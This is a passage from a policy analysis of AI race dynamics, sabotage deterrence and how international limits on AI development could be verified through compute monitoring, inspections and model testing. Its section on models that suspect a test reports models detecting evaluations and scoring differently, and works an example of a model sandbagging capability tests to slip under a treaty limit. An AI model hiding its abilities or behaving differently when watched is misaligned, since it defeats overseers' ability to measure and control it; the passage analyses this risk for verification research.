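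The effect is easiest to see with two equal rivals who know they are equal. Cutting safety by *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *dm*/4. Balancing that gain against the added risk gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to 1. With *e* = 1:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |
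| 20 | 88% | 90% |

If decisiveness is low enough, cutting corners improves a side's chances too little to justify the risk, so learning that the race is close does no harm. Learning that the race is lopsided still leads the weaker side to stop taking that risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. When *m* is about 6, a side with a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65 percent of the time.

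One view is that races become more decisive as they near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed a bomb was within reach. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. By this reasoning, openness about AI would be most useful early in a race and most dangerous near the end.

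The other historical evidence is thinner, with only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy. The public launch of Sputnik started a close race in space, while South Africa's secret bomb program started none. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the Soviets might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles they had. But American satellites revealed the small number in 1961, and the United States kept building missiles. The danger in that race was also war, rather than an accident during development.

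It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Sacks assumes both that a small lead determines who finishes first and that finishing first determines much else. Sixteen times the computing power has given the United States a lead of only about half a year, which counts against the first assumption. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confidence in rapid progress as a sign of high decisiveness, and AI developers now have plenty of that confidence. In 2023 the three researchers warned against hype about imminent human-level AI, citing experts who thought it was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected.

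A wider American lead might not calm the race either. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But the paper also cites related work in which a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. Chip controls that widen the lead might therefore make a very hostile rival more reckless, even if they would discourage a milder one.

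### The sprint at the end

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why fear of catastrophe would not stop the race by itself. In Tan's model, a disaster hurts both sides equally, whoever caused it. Suppose AGI is worth 4 to whoever deploys it, deploying costs 1, and there is an even chance of a disaster that does 10 in damage to each side. Deploying first is then worth 2 − 5 − 1 = −4, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −5. So each side prefers to deploy, even though both would be better off at 0 if neither did. A worse disaster would not change this preference, because it would lower both figures by the same amount. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a government that holds back from a first strike can expect to avoid retaliation.

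The result depends on assuming that if one side waits, the other goes ahead. Verification can change that assumption. If inspectors show that the rival cannot deploy for years, waiting is worth 0 for now and both sides can take their time. If they show that the rival is about to deploy, waiting is worth −5 again and the slower side may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore expects verification to calm the race early on and intensify it at the end.

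Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. If the loser could count on 40 percent of it, deploying first would be worth −4.8 and waiting −4.2, so neither side would rush. But the loser would have no way to make a winner with a lasting monopoly share.

### Sabotage in place of a first strike

A government that saw its rival starting the final sprint might attack the project instead of joining in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and that this threat should deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a one-round game between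 the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most growth but each side does better by sabotaging the other.

Ellsberg's critical risk applies here with little change. Suppose a government values a world without AI dominance at 0, a rival's dominance at −100, and successful sabotage at −20, because the rival will retaliate. It will attack if it thinks the rival has more than a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance. If it can sabotage the rival covertly, and values that at −5, the threshold is 5 percent, and a rumor might be enough. If only a missile strike would work, and it values that at −60, the threshold is 60 percent. Sabotage that does the attacker little harm makes the threat believable, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

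Better information would prevent some mistaken attacks, but critics doubt that governments could get it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on observing a rival's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that MAIM assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to smarter-than-human AI. If the last steps happen quickly inside one company's computers, there may be no such level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

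Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, so governments should adopt measures to keep it from becoming destabilizing. This is a reasonable point about motives, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to observe. Rivals also have options besides sabotage. When the United States was building the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union spied on the project and probably sped up its own by a year or two. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

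### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison can still supply useful concepts and warnings, including warnings about what will not apply to AI. The security dilemma does apply, since two governments that would both prefer a slower, safer race can still speed up because neither trusts the other to slow down.

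A country with missile submarines at sea can fall behind in missiles and still deter an attack, so it does not have to react to every rumor. AI has no settled equivalent of this retaliatory force. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose creating something similar by making American AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to cut corners on safety. In the earlier race model, this amounts to lower enmity. With a gap of 0.1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.5. Existing nuclear forces may already provide some of this security, as long as AI does not help an enemy find the submarines.

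A lasting monopoly would also be new. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from Soviet spying that a rival AI project could stay close behind even if the leader kept wartime levels of secrecy. The present gap of about half a year fits that view. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a half-year lead might become permanent, and Cold War history offers no test of that possibility.

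Private developers increase the number of teams in the race. In the example with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, having five teams instead of two raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent when teams know nothing, and to 67 percent in the other two cases. American companies also race one another, and reassuring them about China would not stop that.

The danger in the race models comes from the technology, so even a friendly rival is a threat if it is careless. Each side therefore needs to know how much safety work the other is doing. In both models, however, public information means knowing the other side's capability, and each side remains free to cut its safety work. The laboratories with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 could have kept the risk at 25 percent if each had agreed to maintain its safety level and been able to confirm that the other was doing so.

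## How limits on AI development could be verified

Two rivals can hold each other to an agreed level of caution only if each can check something about the other's AI. A government could count its rival's chips, watch the data centres that house them, examine the training runs that produce new models, or test the finished models. Most proposals start with compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that compute is easier to monitor than other inputs because an advanced model needs thousands of specialized chips running for months. Algorithms and training data take up very little physical space, and electricity has too many other uses to be a clear sign of AI development.

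A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI rules, would take 90 days on about 32,000 hypothetical chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice. That many chips are hard to hide. But counting them doesn't show how carefully a rival tests its models, so a limit on compute is only a proxy for the safety that both sides want.

### Four things to establish

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, each government declares its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. The other side then has to establish that

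1. the declared work happened as described,
2. that work complied with the rules,
3. the declared data centres did no other large job, and
4. the government did not leave any large data centre out.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government will build in secret, and the chance of detection will be about 30 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points.

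| Layer | What the other side observes | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records that the chips make of their own work | Versions existed but were probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions needed redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs | Methods of analysis were incomplete |
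| Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers, and contradictions between them | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepts and hacking turn up | Governments already did this |

### How a government might evade each layer

A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job, so a government could not later deny a training run. A second feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. A government would have to hack chips in its own possession to get around these features, and that may not be very hard. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification.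 Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory.

Taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. A tap copies a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors check whether the sample fits the declared job. A cheater could encrypt the data or keep it inside hardware the tap cannot reach.

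Inspectors would use sensors to estimate the total work the chips did, then subtract the work accounted for by declared jobs. They could confirm those jobs by rerunning random pieces of them on computers that both sides trust. If a developer faked the results for 5 percent of a run's 1,000 pieces, rerunning 50 would give a 93 percent chance of catching at least one fake, unless the developer could fake results that hold up when repeated.

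The subtraction is less precise. If the sensors can be off by 5 percent, a country with 10,000 chips can hide the work of 500, and a country with a million can hide the work of 50,000, which is enough for a run of more than 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Baker and colleagues accept that off-chip devices suit rules under which a small share of undeclared computing does little harm.

The other three layers, whistleblower programs, interviews and spies, depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each layer had an even chance of exposing a violation, independent of the others, together they would expose 87.5 percent of violations. But a government that confines the project to a small, loyal and closely watched team may defeat all three at once. If that happened in one case in five, the figure would fall to 70 percent. Such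 teams can get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues thought of a plausible answer to every evasion they identified, but these answers are untested. The researchers expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until engineers make much more progress.

### Inspectors in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but they are more hopeful about acting soon. They argue that giving inspectors access can often make up for what the technology cannot yet do. For example, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave, rather than wait for chips that securely report their own location.

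They would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could carry out the run described above if the distance between them slowed training only a little.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. One solution Scher and Thiergart propose is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but it could not exchange the large updates needed to train a big model together with other groups. Inspectors would have to examine the cabling, but they would not need to see the code.

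This would work well for a ban on large training runs, but not if both sides want to keep training large models, because the slow links would also stop the permitted runs. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments are strongly committed to an agreement, but governments with secrets to protect have often refused this kind of visit.

### Declaring large runs instead of banning them

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a less ambitious, hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country could carry out a training run above a set amount of compute only if it declared the run in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop such runs, but each would have warning of what the other was doing.

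National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run office would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence. If the office found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access to the site. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

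Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leader that expected this would give away its advantage by announcing its runs. A government must also stand to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up than it could gain through secrecy. Daley assumes both conditions without arguing for them.

The office also has to work quickly. Daley writes that late detection "provides information, not a warning". Suppose an undeclared run takes 90 days, the office checks records every 30 days, and a challenge takes 45 days to resolve. If the run begins just after a check, the office detects it by day 30 and resolves the challenge by day 75, 15 days before the run ends. If the office checks only every 90 days, it may not resolve the challenge until day 135, six weeks after the run ends, and by then the owner has had time to copy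 the model.

### The loop between spying and doubt

Even routine records can reveal sensitive information. Monthly reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power readings, hiring data and satellite images, they might show how fast a country could expand its AI work in an emergency. A government that hands over records also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from stored copies.

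Daley argues that this sets off a loop. A government that fears spying restricts the records it provides, which makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Politicians and officials who have to approve the agreement cite this doubt and demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Better AI tools can make the loop worse, because the tools that find a hidden training run in the data also find other secrets there.

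Some doubts about verification will be well founded. At the time of the test-ban talks, a country could in principle have muffled an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find.

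Like Schelling's warning systems, the loop settles down if each round of demands is smaller than the last. The Soviet Union eventually let American inspectors count its missiles, although its generals had objected. Daley describes a mechanism and gives some history, but does not measure how strong the loop would be for AI.

### Filterability

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should be able to learn whether a country is complying without learning anything else through the same channel. The country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on a promise to ignore other secrets.

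A sealed device at a data centre would reveal very little if it reported only whether chip use this month exceeded the agreed limit. But if inspectors could choose the threshold, they could start in the middle of the possible range and halve the range with each answer. Ten answers would narrow the true figure to 1/1,024 of the original range. A system that filters what inspectors learn would have to fix the question, restrict how often they can ask it, and account for what they could infer by combining the answers with other sources.

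Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole agreement with a hostile state. A filter also wouldn't stop spy agencies from collecting information in other ways. Daley wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to start joint tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on similar tests before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions, and AI negotiators will probably have less time.

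### Why a compute threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers find ways to do more with less compute. For example, if better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a system that needed the threshold amount one year would need only a third of it the next.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
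|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

This is already a practical problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. At the invented rate in the table, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about two years of progress. But inspectors would then have to look for runs that need only about 3,200 chips, which a country with a million chips could easily hide within the sensors' margin of error.

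Models also gain ability after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Some models also do better when they work through a problem at greater length during use, which requires no new training run. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' scores have grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before, and developers turned to these methods at roughly that time. The timing does not prove that the methods caused the change, but a threshold that counts only pretraining would miss whatever they added.

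### Models that suspect a test

Negotiators could keep limits from becoming outdated by restricting what a model can do instead of how much compute is used to train it. Inspectors would then have to test the model, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

In a study published in November, two OpenAI researchers compared six models' behavior on a safety test with their behavior in similar real work. The test measured whether a model respected warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real cases. They did 10 to 37 percentage points worse on the test than in real use. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose passed 61 percent of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions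 passed 23 percent.

That study examined models' behavior rather than their ability, and its test cases only roughly matched real ones. But the same difficulty would arise under a treaty, where a developer would want its model to look weak. Suppose an agreement bars any model that succeeds at more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model can do 80 percent of them, but it treats 70 percent of the tasks as likely tests and succeeds at only 20 percent of those. Its measured score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20, or 38 percent, so the agreement would allow it. A government could deliberately train a model to do this.

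Monitoring models as they work partly substitutes for testing them. Companies often have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit and, for the first, that it could reliably monitor its model.

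OpenAI faced the problem described in the race models, where caution puts a developer at a disadvantage if nobody can confirm that rivals are being cautious too. In September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying this came at a "real competitive cost", and reports that OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

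OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick alongside other tests. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance each time has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. But loss does not measure anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for the ability of four OpenAI models, measured on an index Anthropic uses internally.

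| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the loss figure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue high scores.

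These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose doing that. They also matter less for the most recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved a great deal since. So perplexity would have been a poor guide to progress in 2024, but may be a better one now.

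Verification is the larger gap in the industry limits that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November, which would be tied to a perplexity metric. The plan did not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot check the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

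Kaplan prefers using several checks at once, including measuring a model's ability after all training is finished, testing directly whether it can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and a company would wait for a set period before using a new model to build the next one. The checks on ability and evasion again depend on tests that a model may recognize, and the auditors would need access to secrets.

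Anthropic has already tried a form of outside verification by letting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted much of the published report. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details could have shown competitors how to speed up. If a company that invited reviewers in cannot fully open its records to the public, a government is unlikely to show more to a rival state.

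### Starting and ending an agreement

Governments may need to start with confidence-building measures rather than a treaty. These measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point to them and suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come. They also note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behavior before it happens. The dialogue that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in November concerned nuclear risks, for which the tools are older.

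If governments did limit AI, they would have to decide when to loosen the limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None included conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of them mainly set rules for countries that want to leave early.

Finke imagines China and the members of NATO signing a five-year cap on training compute. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the governments could not agree, they could extend it for two years or let it end. A condition such as "no serious AI accidents" would be easy to check but a poor guide to the danger, because safe behavior under the cap is weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an accident. A panel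 of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would hesitate to let it decide for them.

A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest such project so far took about four months. A member that detected the construction on the first day and gave notice at once would be free to respond just as the new centre opened. If it detected the construction two months late, the outsider would have a two-month head start. The notice period therefore works only if intelligence agencies find new data centres almost immediately.

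Finke expects the cap to rise in steps, and acknowledges that AI would keep improving under it. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, a training run of fixed size would achieve as much after five years as one 243 times larger does today. An unchanged cap would therefore become much less restrictive, and negotiators might spend those years arguing over how far to lower it.

### What verification might save

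The Congressional Budget Office has published figures for nuclear forces, but there appears to be no comparable published estimate of what verified limits on AI would save. The savings would differ from those on missiles because companies buy AI chips mainly to make money, and most companies would still want them if China turned out to be further behind than expected.

Some savings from verification are easier to imagine. If laboratories could confirm that their rivals had also paused, each would lose less from a pause like OpenAI's. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, and its companies could sell more. Daley's agreement might spare a government an emergency effort to catch up with a rival that had not moved ahead.

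Baker and colleagues calculate that if the security features in 4 million advanced chips proved unreliable, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Building better features into new chips as companies replaced old ones would cost much less but take years. Research has been cheap so far. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for work on one leading type of verification device, and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

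Suppose a government would start a $100 billion crash program now, as a precaution, if it expected no warning. With reliable monitoring, it could wait, and it sees a 20 percent chance of needing the program later. Its expected spending would fall to $20 billion, saving $80 billion. That would not cover replacing 4 million chips, but it would cover adding sensors to them at $2,000 each, or $8 billion in total. A government that insisted on certainty would start the crash program anyway, and would have paid for the sensors too.
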